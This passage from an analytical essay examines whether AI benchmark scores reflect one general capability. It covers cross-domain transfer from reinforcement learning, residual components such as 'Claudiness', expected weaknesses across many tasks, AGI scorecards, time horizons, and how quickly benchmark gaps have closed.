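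*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) provides a cleaner case, though its training and test tasks are much more alike. It describes models that learned to find counterexamples to mathematical claims and then took ordinary mathematics tests. The GSM8K comparison is the most informative because the model already gave its answers in the right format before training. Its accuracy rose from 83% to 88% after reinforcement learning, whereas it was 82% after imitation alone. Reinforcement learning on one kind of mathematics therefore slightly improved performance on another, even with no formatting problem to correct.

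### New skills or access to old ones

Training a model in one domain can improve its performance in another, either by teaching something both domains need or by helping the model use what it already knows. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these effects in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and questions about tables. For each domain, they trained separate models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from that domain alone, then tested them on 13 tasks.

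The model improved noticeably at mathematics, code and science when trained on other domains, but improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining data, which contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science but few logic puzzles. On this view, almost any reinforcement learning can bring out knowledge that a model already has, but improving in an unfamiliar domain requires learning something new.

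Cheng and colleagues also compared trained and untrained models over many attempts at the same problem. If training only makes a model more reliable at finding answers within its reach, an untrained model should catch up given enough tries. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up at 64 attempts, but the 32-billion-parameter one never did. On Zebra Puzzle, where the solver uses clues to deduce facts such as who lives in which house, trained models of both sizes solved problems that their untrained versions did not. The researchers advise caution because these results depend partly on how much randomness they allow in the answers.

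*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports the idea that mathematics gains often come from existing knowledge. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did, even though chat prompts can hardly teach a model much mathematics. Transfer from mathematics to chat was weaker. Improvement on open-ended requests required a model as the scorer, and rewards based only on checkable answers soon stopped helping. The experiments covered only single replies without extended reasoning, so they don't show whether the same holds for long, multi-step tasks.

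The correlation may have a real common cause that is narrower than general intelligence. A model that follows instructions, works through a problem and states its answer clearly will do better on nearly every benchmark. Improving these skills would raise many scores together, but the model's knowledge would limit the gains.

### Inferring causes from a leaderboard

Researchers can run training experiments only on a few models, so some have tried to infer causes from existing scores. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) analyzed the scores of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They conclude that general problem-solving influences instruction following, which in turn influences advanced mathematics.

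An ordinary correlation has no direction, so the method relies on differences between groups of models. Jin and colleagues grouped the models by the base model from which other developers had fine-tuned them, and fitted three capabilities to the variants of four base models. In each group, z₁ is general reasoning, z₂ is instruction following and z₃ is advanced mathematics:

z₁ = ε₁

z₂ = w₁₂z₁ + ε₂

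z₃ = w₁₃z₁ + w₂₃z₂ + ε₃

The weights w show how strongly one capability affects another, and each ε contains influences on a single capability. The weights may differ between groups, but capabilities must combine to produce benchmark scores in the same way in every group. This requirement greatly narrows the choice of capabilities and their order, but several versions still fit the data equally well.

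The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. The relations must be linear, effects must run in one direction only, which excludes mutualism, and the influences in ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ must be independent of one another. A skilled team might improve both instruction following and mathematics by using separate data for each. The method could then show an effect of one capability on the other when the team's work was a common cause of both improvements, as happens in the contingent world. Grouping by base model removes differences in pretraining, but not differences between fine-tuning teams.

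The first link is also fragile. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, z₁ changed from general reasoning into a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following, though the link from instruction following to mathematics remained. To test that second link, they fine-tuned three models on about 500 instruction-following examples, and scores on hard mathematics problems improved. This experiment is better evidence than the inferred diagram because the researchers changed one thing themselves. They suggest that some gains on mathematics tests after fine-tuning come from better instruction following rather than better mathematical reasoning.

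### How far transfer reaches

In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics generally improved scores less on tasks that were less like mathematics. Scores rose by 26 points on mathematics, 15 on graduate science, 11 on programming, 3 on medical questions and 1 on instruction following. The 18-point gain on questions in conversation is an exception, but the starting score there was only 10%, so the model may again have learned mainly to answer in the right form.

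Cheng and colleagues' results show a sharper limit on transfer to logic puzzles. Their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on all six domains, scored 39% on Zebra Puzzle. Two models that other teams had trained on mathematics, starting from the same base model, scored 1% or less. Those two did better on MATH500, a set of competition problems, scoring 81% and 87% while Cheng and colleagues' model scored 77%. The gap on Zebra Puzzle probably exaggerates the lack of transfer. The test gives partial credit, so a score near zero suggests that the mathematics models often failed to produce a valid answer. Cheng and colleagues' model had also practised this type of puzzle.

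A test's subject alone is a poor guide to how far the test is from the training material. On HiTab, which asks questions about tables, the broadly trained model scored 74%, against 54% and 50% for the two mathematics models. On FinQA, which uses tables from financial reports, all three scored between 35% and 38%. Difficulty also affects transfer, as Cheng and colleagues found that training in other domains helped much less on AIME and LiveCodeBench than on easier tests of mathematics and programming. Harder training material can reduce transfer too. When they trained a model only on the more difficult mathematics problems, its AIME score was 6 points higher than after training on the full range, but its score on HumanEval, a test of short programs, was 9 points lower.

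Newer experiments differ on which domains transfer well. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, used small models and six similar domains. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0. Mathematics was among the least useful training domains overall. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), mathematics was the most useful of four. Nine of the twelve combinations of training and test domain showed an improvement, and the largest was 25.9 points, from mathematics to general reasoning. Training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered the mathematics figure by 4.0 points. These figures are bounds on accuracy instead of measured scores, so they can't be compared directly with Yang and colleagues' gains.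 The difference still suggests that transfer depends on the model, the tests and the training recipe as well as the training and test domains.

Yang and colleagues also measured overlap inside the model during training. Each batch of examples produces a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to do better on that batch. For a small adjustment of size η based on gradient g₁ from one domain, the error on another domain with gradient g₂ changes by about

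−η(g₁ · g₂)

Training on one domain also helps the other if the two gradients point in similar directions, has no immediate effect on it if they are at right angles, and harms it if they point in opposing directions. The measured alignments between domains were all small, but gradients from small batches are noisy and would look only weakly aligned even if the domains shared a good deal. Even so, a training schedule that favoured domains with better alignment and more room for learning achieved average accuracy 1.6 to 2.8 points higher than other schedules.

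Overlapping elements explain this mixture of strong, weak and occasionally negative transfer better than a single ability does. Related tasks share many of the elements that training improves, and distant tasks share few. The experiments don't rule out a single ability, which could produce a similar pattern if mathematics training raised it only slightly and mostly taught skills specific to mathematics. Training on many domains might build a more general ability than training on one. Cheng and colleagues tested their broadly trained models on IFEval and LiveBench, which lie outside the six training domains. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 36% on IFEval and 19% on LiveBench, slightly below the 40% and 20% of a rival that another team had trained mainly on science and mathematics. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 55% and 34%. The two mathematics models of that size scored 38%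 and 55% on IFEval and about 28% to 29% on LiveBench. On LiveBench, broad training gave a clear advantage only in the larger model, where the gain was about six points.

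## What a general factor leaves unexplained

A model's general score predicts most of its benchmark results fairly well, but it doesn't explain all the differences between models. The best-known description of the remaining differences is the second component of Epoch AI's PCA. This component contrasts two groups of benchmarks, and the seven benchmarks below account for just over 80% of its squared weights.

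| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated software company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting from a picture where a ball will land | −0.28 |
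| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at carrying out tasks on a computer than its general level predicts, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Burnham had described the component in roughly these terms before a colleague said, "it's Claude", and Burnham called it "Claudiness". The top five models are two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The bottom five are all from OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o, and o4-mini. A model's score on this component doesn't indicate how good it is overall, since GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini are both in the bottom five but are a full unit apart on Ho and colleagues' capability scale.

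PCA makes its components uncorrelated, so Claudiness would be uncorrelated with the general component whatever the models were like. PCA also requires that if we multiply the two components' weights for each benchmark and add up the products, the total is zero. The general component's weights are all positive, so some of Claudiness's weights must be negative. The negative weight for FrontierMath therefore doesn't show that training a model to use a computer makes it worse at mathematics. Krakauer's mostly negative residual correlations have a similar arithmetical cause.

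The component is also only borderline significant, because it is barely larger than its counterpart in random tables of the same shape. All the later components look like noise. Epoch AI filled in missing scores with a weighted average from the five most similar models, which could distort a component this small. Six of the seven benchmarks in the table are not among the twelve with the largest weights in the first component, so Claudiness mainly describes tests that the general component covers least. Burnham takes Claudiness seriously because it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

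Later results that don't rely on PCA support part of the pattern. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, but estimates a model's capability from its mathematics or software results alone. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well at mathematics as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the software advantage has lasted through most generations of Claude. The weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general scores. Small differences are uncertain because a domain score can be based on only two benchmarks.

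Ho and colleagues found similar specialisation in two benchmarks that their single capability score predicts badly. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions are too high for models like Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for models like Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, where a model has to work out a location from images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on tasks that involve images.

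Across a wider set of benchmarks, Epoch AI reports rank correlations with the ECI from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. A model's ECI rank accounts for 92% of the variance in its benchmark rank at the highest correlation and only 21% at the lowest. The ECI includes these benchmarks, which raises the correlations. A low correlation may mean that a benchmark measures something unusual, but it can also result from having few models or models of similar ability.

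### A battery built to separate abilities

Most benchmarks require several abilities at once, so a low score doesn't show which one is lacking. Haznitrama and colleagues therefore adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use to isolate single functions and gave them to ten models released in 2025.

- **Raven's matrices** test abstract reasoning. The model sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing and has to work out what belongs there.
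- **Spatial working memory** requires searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening any that the model should have ruled out.
- **The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test** measures flexibility. The model matches cards by a hidden rule, learns only whether each match was right, and has to notice when the rule changes.

The models could see their earlier moves throughout the last two tests, so the tests show how well a model uses information it can see, but not whether it can remember that information.

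The overall score correlates at 0.86 with the models' average on eleven ordinary benchmarks, so generally better models usually do better here too. The picture version of the matrices correlates at only 0.09 with that average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns, among the six models with results on both. This could indicate a separate ability to reason about visual patterns, but ten models are too few to establish it, since the 95% interval around 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68.

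Nine people solved about 44% of the matrices made of text, while people in an earlier study solved 81% of the picture version. The models, by contrast, did better with text, and the best of them matched or beat the human participants on the text versions of all three tests. In the box test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 when text accompanied them, although the text added no new information about the boxes. GPT-5 could therefore follow the rules of the search but had trouble reading the images or using what they showed.

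A low score may also reflect the answer format. When Haznitrama and colleagues switched the text matrices from multiple choice to answers the model wrote itself, GPT-5's score rose from 54% to 60.5%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56% to 38.5%. In the picture version of the box test, weaker models often named a box that did not exist or gave no readable answer. Stronger models were more likely to lose track of which boxes they had ruled out, and only this kind of error is good evidence about spatial working memory.

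### The weakest of many tasks

A strong general factor still leaves room for large weaknesses when a model faces many tasks. Suppose we rescale the scores on every task to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models, and the general factor explains 75% of the variance on each. A model's score is then

score = √0.75 × G + 0.5 × e

G is the model's general level, and e is an influence specific to that model and task. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The residual, 0.5 × e, accounts for the unexplained 25% of the variance, so its standard deviation is √0.25, or 0.5.

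If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of 100 values of e will average about −2.5. A model's weakest result should therefore be about 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 standard deviations below what its general level predicts. The table gives the expected shortfall for other numbers of tasks and shares of variance.

| Variance explained by the general factor | Worst of 10 tasks | Worst of 100 tasks | Worst of 1,000 tasks |
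|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| 75% | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.03 |

We would expect a model whose general level is one standard deviation above average to score 0.87 standard deviations above average on a typical task, but 0.39 below average on its worst of 100 tasks. It should fall below average on about four of the 100. A model two standard deviations above average would usually stay above average even on its worst task.

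Real residuals are correlated. Claude models tend to score above their general level on several software tests at once, and below it on several tests with images. If the 100 tasks formed ten groups of ten, and a model had the same residual on every task in a group, there would be only ten independent residuals. The expected largest shortfall would then be 0.77 instead of 1.25, but it would affect ten tasks.

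Some of the shortfall may also be noise. If chance accounts for 10 of the 25 percentage points of unexplained variance, the real residuals have a standard deviation of 0.39, and the largest real weakness in 100 tasks would be about 0.97. The task with the worst measured result would look better on a repeat, because bad luck helped put it last. On average, only 60% of its measured shortfall would be real, or 0.75 of the 1.25. Chance can matter even more on particular tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of the easier picture version of Haznitrama and colleagues' box test, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

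Differences in test conditions create residuals too, and repeating a test under the same conditions won't remove them. A company that builds better software for tests in one subject can make its model look specialised in that subject.

Other differences between tasks are too consistent to be chance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes results for GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. With six attempts at each task, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with an even chance at each attempt would fail all six on fewer than 2% of tasks. However, some tasks of this length may be hard for every model, so the consistent failures may not be weaknesses peculiar to GPT-5.

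A model also often has a weakness that a rival lacks. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three points ahead of every other model on its overall index. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy recorded up to then but did worse than other leading models on hallucination, meaning false answers given as fact. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid such errors could have chosen another model.

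Choosing among several models for each task reduces the expected shortfall. If two models have the same general level and independent residuals, and we use the better one for each task, the worst shortfall in 100 tasks falls from 1.25 to about 0.7, and with three models it falls to about 0.45. The reduction would be smaller if the models tended to have the same weaknesses.

### Weaknesses that all models share

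The standard deviations in this calculation compare models with one another and do not measure distance from human performance. If nearly every model fails a task, a model can fail it too without showing a shortfall. To find weaknesses that all models share, researchers need an outside standard, such as human performance.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the abilities of a well-educated adult as its standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from factor analyses of human test scores, and gives each a maximum of 10 points. A total of 100 would mean AGI.

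| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled between the two models, but three of the ten abilities did not improve. The extreme case is long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it, such as a grocery list or the ending of a user's draft novel from the day before. Both models scored 0, so a factor analysis of models like these would leave this ability out, however important it is.

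Whether a total of 57 is a fair summary depends on how much a strength in one area should make up for a weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with no lasting memory could still get 9 points towards AGI for speed, and asks whether such a system can be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, so one very low score pulls down the result. GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 out of 100 on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8, but the paper gives a geometric mean of 1.9.

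The geometric mean of 1.9 depends largely on how the calculation treats zero. The geometric mean of any set of scores that includes a zero is zero, so the paper must have replaced the zero with a small number, about 0.0001 judging from its result. If it had used 1 instead, the mean would have been 18.8. The separate scores therefore show where a model is weak better than any total does.

The zeros for memory also apply only to models released up to August 2025. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. Reynolds notes that many systems make up for missing stored memory by using very large context windows (the text a model can take into account at once) or by looking up saved information. *MemGround* (2026), a game-based memory test, runs GPT-5.2 both on its own and with two add-on memory systems. A low memory score for a model tested on its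 own may therefore understate what a product built on it can remember.

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test a related ability, improving with experience. It reported that AI systems seemed to struggle. But learning a game over repeated attempts is not the same as remembering a conversation from yesterday, so this result does not change the zeros in the table.

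A model with a high general score can also fail almost completely on an unfamiliar kind of test. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 Pro had an ECI of 161.7, the highest of any model when it came out in April 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the standard version of GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose workings the model has to discover. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The models often recognized the local effect of an action but misunderstood how the whole environment worked. Both models were available by April 2026, and their scores don't show what later models can do.

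Time horizons offer another outside standard because they measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares nine benchmarks, using published scores and estimates of how long the tasks take people. On science questions, competition mathematics and software, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more. On OSWorld and WebArena, where the model operates a computer or a website, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

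METR suggests poor tools as one possible reason for the gap. OSWorld's developers found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures they examined. But WebArena can give the model a web page's contents as text, and its horizon was similarly short, so inaccurate clicks are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Time horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software and reasoning, which doubled every two to six months. METR put computer use about two years behind. This fits the fiftyfold gap, which is between five and six doublings, or nearly two years at four months each. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

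These estimates are rough. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it had to assume that success falls with task length at the same rate as on its own software tasks. Time horizons also don't suit every domain. In tests of video understanding, questions about longer videos were barely harder than those about short ones, so METR did not calculate a horizon from them.

The fortyfold to hundredfold gap dates from March 2025, and both groups of abilities may have improved since. In September 2026, METR's main page on time horizons still referred readers to the 2025 comparison for other domains. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, a wider range than most of these benchmarks cover.

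## Whether the remaining gaps will close together

Step 4 of the argument is that the tasks models fail depend on the general factor. This is uncertain, because training in one domain helps in some others and does little for the rest. Even if a single capability determined every score, models could still solve those tasks years apart, which would make step 5 false.

### A perfect correlation and a two-year wait

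The table shows the best model's scores over time on two hypothetical benchmarks, calculated with Ho and colleagues' equation. Both benchmarks have a slope of 4, and their difficulties, the capabilities at which a model scores 50%, are 2.5 and 3.6. The best model's capability rises at the usual 0.55 units a year.

| Year | Best model's capability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
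| 0 | 2.50 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 3.05 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 3.60 | 99% | 50% |
| 3 | 4.15 | 99.9% | 90% |

Any model that beats another on the easier benchmark also beats it on the harder one, so the rank correlation between them is exactly 1. The best model still reaches 50% on the harder one two years later:

lag = (D₂ − D₁) / yearly growth in capability = 1.1 / 0.55 = 2 years

At growth rates of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, the 95% interval, the lag is 1.6 to 2.4 years. If the harder benchmark had a difficulty of 8.0, the lag would be ten years, but the rank correlation would still be 1. The timing depends on the spread of difficulties, which a table of correlations does not show.

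How long a benchmark takes to saturate also depends on its slope, α. For a score to go from 10% to 90%, capability has to rise by (2 ln 9)/α, or 4.39/α. That takes eight years with a slope of 1, two years with a slope of 4 and one year with a slope of 8. With a shallow slope, models solve even the tasks within one benchmark at different times. Epoch AI treats a steep curve as a sign that a benchmark will saturate quickly.

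For the tasks that matter most here, we don't know the benchmark's difficulty or slope well. Suppose the best model scores 2% on a new benchmark. If the slope is 4, the benchmark's difficulty is 0.97 units above the model's capability, and the leading models should reach 50% in 1.8 years. They would need 0.9 years if the slope were 8, and 3.5 years if it were 2. If every model scores zero, we can't use the scores to set an upper limit on how long it will take to reach 50%.

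### How quickly earlier gaps closed

Five benchmarks where models did badly at first, or still have clear room to improve, give some idea of how fast the gaps are actually closing.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 months | Corrected set of 43 problems instead of the original 50 |
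| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% (March 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | 11 months | More computation per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 5 months | 99.9% with a different harness |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 9% (January 2025) | 48.4% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | 13 months | Organisers removed some questions after launch |
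| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | – | Not a launch score; OpenAI compared two of its own models |

The later FrontierMath score and both OSWorld 2.0 scores are the company's own figures, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The early FrontierMath score comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and the early ARC-AGI-3 score comes from ARC Prize's paper introducing the test. The two Gemini scores come from Google's announcement of the model. They date from February 2026, so the best scores on those two benchmarks are probably higher now.

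Newer models have also come out since September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first on Artificial Analysis's overall index. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) covers OpenAI's November release but reports results only for other tests. On one of these, Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step professional assignments, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra.

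The ARC-AGI-3 row depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the test and the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for its Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The 99.9% that OpenAI quotes comes from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting let the model retain its earlier reasoning, and the other compressed the history of a long session. So a good part of this gap closed without any change to the models.

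Models in the table went from near zero to most of the available points on three of the five benchmarks in 14 months or less, so a very low score doesn't necessarily mean that a gap will take long to close. But the gaps closed one after another. In February 2026 a model scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and a month later ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, on which no leading model reached 1%. Test designers could still find unfamiliar tasks that no model could do, even though nearly every person can.

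The speeds also differ more than a steady rise in one capability would suggest. We can compare them in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because the logistic equation is a straight line on that scale. The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 5.8 log-odds in about five months, while the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 2.2 in 13 months. If capability rises by 0.55 to 0.69 units a year, ARC-AGI-3 would need a slope of 20 to 25 to rise that fast. More likely, developers improved something specific, such as how models handle long interactive sessions. The estimate is rough because tiny errors in a score near zero greatly change its log-odds.

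The starting scores are low because designers build new benchmarks from tasks that current models fail. This can also exaggerate later progress. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 500 candidate questions correctly and no chance on another 500. The designers test it once and keep only the questions it gets wrong, which leaves about 850. The model's score on these is zero by construction. If it takes the test again, it will score about 12%, although it hasn't improved. Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions in this way, but against several leading models.

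A more serious problem is that the table includes only gaps that somebody has built a test for. Such a test needs tasks with a scoring rule, and publishing one on which models score low gives developers a target. The record is therefore good evidence that developers quickly close the gaps they can measure, but not evidence of how long the other gaps will last.

Near the top of a benchmark, scores also become less informative about general capability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a blog post with a simple model of this problem, estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, whereas 95% implies 176, give or take 4. Those ECI estimates are about 14 points apart, or about a year of progress at recent rates. The post warns against taking the exact curves seriously, but the last stretch of a benchmark can take a long time even when a single capability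 drives every score.

### Forecasting scores across benchmarks

If one factor underlies the scores, results on some benchmarks should predict results on others, even for models that don't exist yet. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested this on 38 models and six benchmarks. They fitted their equations to the models released earlier and predicted the scores of those released later.

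The first comparison was between four ways of predicting a benchmark score, each using a logistic curve. The first principal component of the other benchmarks predicted best, with a typical error of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for ratings from LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena), 10.2 for training compute and 14.6 for release date.

A forecast has to start from something known in advance, so a two-step method extended the trend in the general score over time and then converted the projected score into a benchmark score. For the leading models, its error was 8.2 points with the principal component as the general score and 9.5 with Chatbot Arena ratings, compared with 12.5 for predicting benchmark scores directly from the date. The forecasts in these tests reached only a short way ahead, in some cases two months.

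Pimpale and colleagues then used the Chatbot Arena version to forecast three agent benchmarks for January 2026. They made one forecast for models running in simple software and another based on the best published results.

| Benchmark | Simple software | Best published results |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, where 1 is the expert level) | 0.73 | – |

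We can check one of these forecasts, 87% on SWE-bench Verified, against Amin's collection of frontier models, in which the highest score up to March 2026 was 81%. The forecast was about six points too high, which is within the method's usual error. The direction of the error is unexpected, because Pimpale and colleagues had warned that leaving out the new reasoning models might make their forecasts too low. Faulty tasks may be one reason, since errors in a benchmark limit the highest score a model can reach, as Ho and colleagues point out. The uncertainty was much greater for harder tasks. The 95% interval for reaching the expert level on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

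Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) ran a later check on many more benchmarks in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected 2,604 published scores from 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid some scores and predicted them from the rest. Two factors gave the best predictions, with a median error of 4.6 points. The same model's score can shift by one to three points between runs, and by more than five when the harness changes, so much of the remaining error could come from differences in testing.

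In their most relevant experiment, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only data from before each model's release and five of its own scores. The median error was 4.8 points. This is strong evidence that new models keep roughly the same profile as earlier ones. It supports step 4 for tasks that several models have already attempted, since every benchmark in the table has scores from at least eight models. This kind of prediction isn't possible for a benchmark with no scores, and where all scores are close to zero, it is easy to be accurate by predicting another score close to zero.

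The timing error implied by a 4.8-point score error depends on the model's current score. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, a leading model at 50% gains about 55 points a year at the current rate, so the error amounts to about a month. At 2%, the same model gains only about four points a year, and the error amounts to more than a year. Score forecasts are therefore least useful for predicting timing on tasks that models have barely begun to solve.

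### Thousands of workplace tasks

Benchmarks sample tasks selectively, so a study that starts from ordinary jobs is a useful comparison. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of work by 41 language models. The tasks were based on 6,648 descriptions from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, with up to two concrete examples of each. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 means that a manager would accept the work without edits.

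The title contrasts crashing waves, in which models go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on tasks of a certain length before moving on to slightly longer ones, with rising tides, in which success improves gradually on short and long tasks alike. Success drops more steeply with task length in a crashing wave. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the log-odds of success fall by 0.27 when a task takes a person ten times as long. In METR's data on software and research tasks, they fall by 1.08. Starting from 60% success, a tenfold increase in length lowers the success rate to about 53% in the first case and 34% in the second.

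On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models gained about as much on long tasks as on short ones, and their gains were similar across most types of job. Average success rates ranged only from 50% for legal work to 69% for the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 if the trend continues. They consider this an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow.

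These results are the best evidence that the gaps will close together, but they still imply that some kinds of work will lag behind others. A rise in success rate from 60% to 70% in 15 months is about 0.35 log-odds a year. Legal work trails installation and repair by 0.81 log-odds, so at that rate it would reach the same success rate about 2.3 years later. This estimate is rough because the averages include weak models and the legal sample is small. Tasks that require higher reliability would take longer still. Mertens and colleagues extrapolate that models will reach near-perfect success rates at average-worker quality around 2035, five years after they pass 85% on most tasks.

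Tasks can also differ greatly in difficulty when the curve against task length is flat, because the difficulty may come from something unrelated to length, such as the need for unusual knowledge. Disagreement between raters would also flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues tested whether errors in the estimated durations could explain the gap between their slope and METR's, and found that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5. Such errors are therefore unlikely to account for most of the gap, but the test doesn't address the other sources of difficulty.

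The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. Before the survey, the researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks that a language model could make at least 10% faster. Each example also had to contain all the information needed, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words of text. These criteria exclude physical work, tasks that require moving between files and programs, and work that depends on repeated exchanges with other people. The sample therefore left out many of the tasks where a gap is most likely to last. The study provides good evidence of a broad rise within self-contained text tasks, but little evidence about whether performance on the excluded tasks will also rise.

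### How growth models represent the spread

Forecasters who model automation need to estimate the gap between the first tasks that AI can take over and the last. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed measuring this gap in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better training methods. The gap is the effective compute needed to train AI that could automate all cognitive tasks, divided by the amount needed for AI that could automate 20% of them, with tasks weighted by economic value.

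We can convert such a ratio into time. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, so a 10,000-fold gap is equivalent to about 1.55 units. At 0.55 units a year, this takes 2.8 years. Using the estimates from the three separate Llama families instead of their average gives a range of 2.0 to 3.3 years. By the same conversion, the 1.1 units between the two invented benchmarks correspond to about 700 times as much effective compute.

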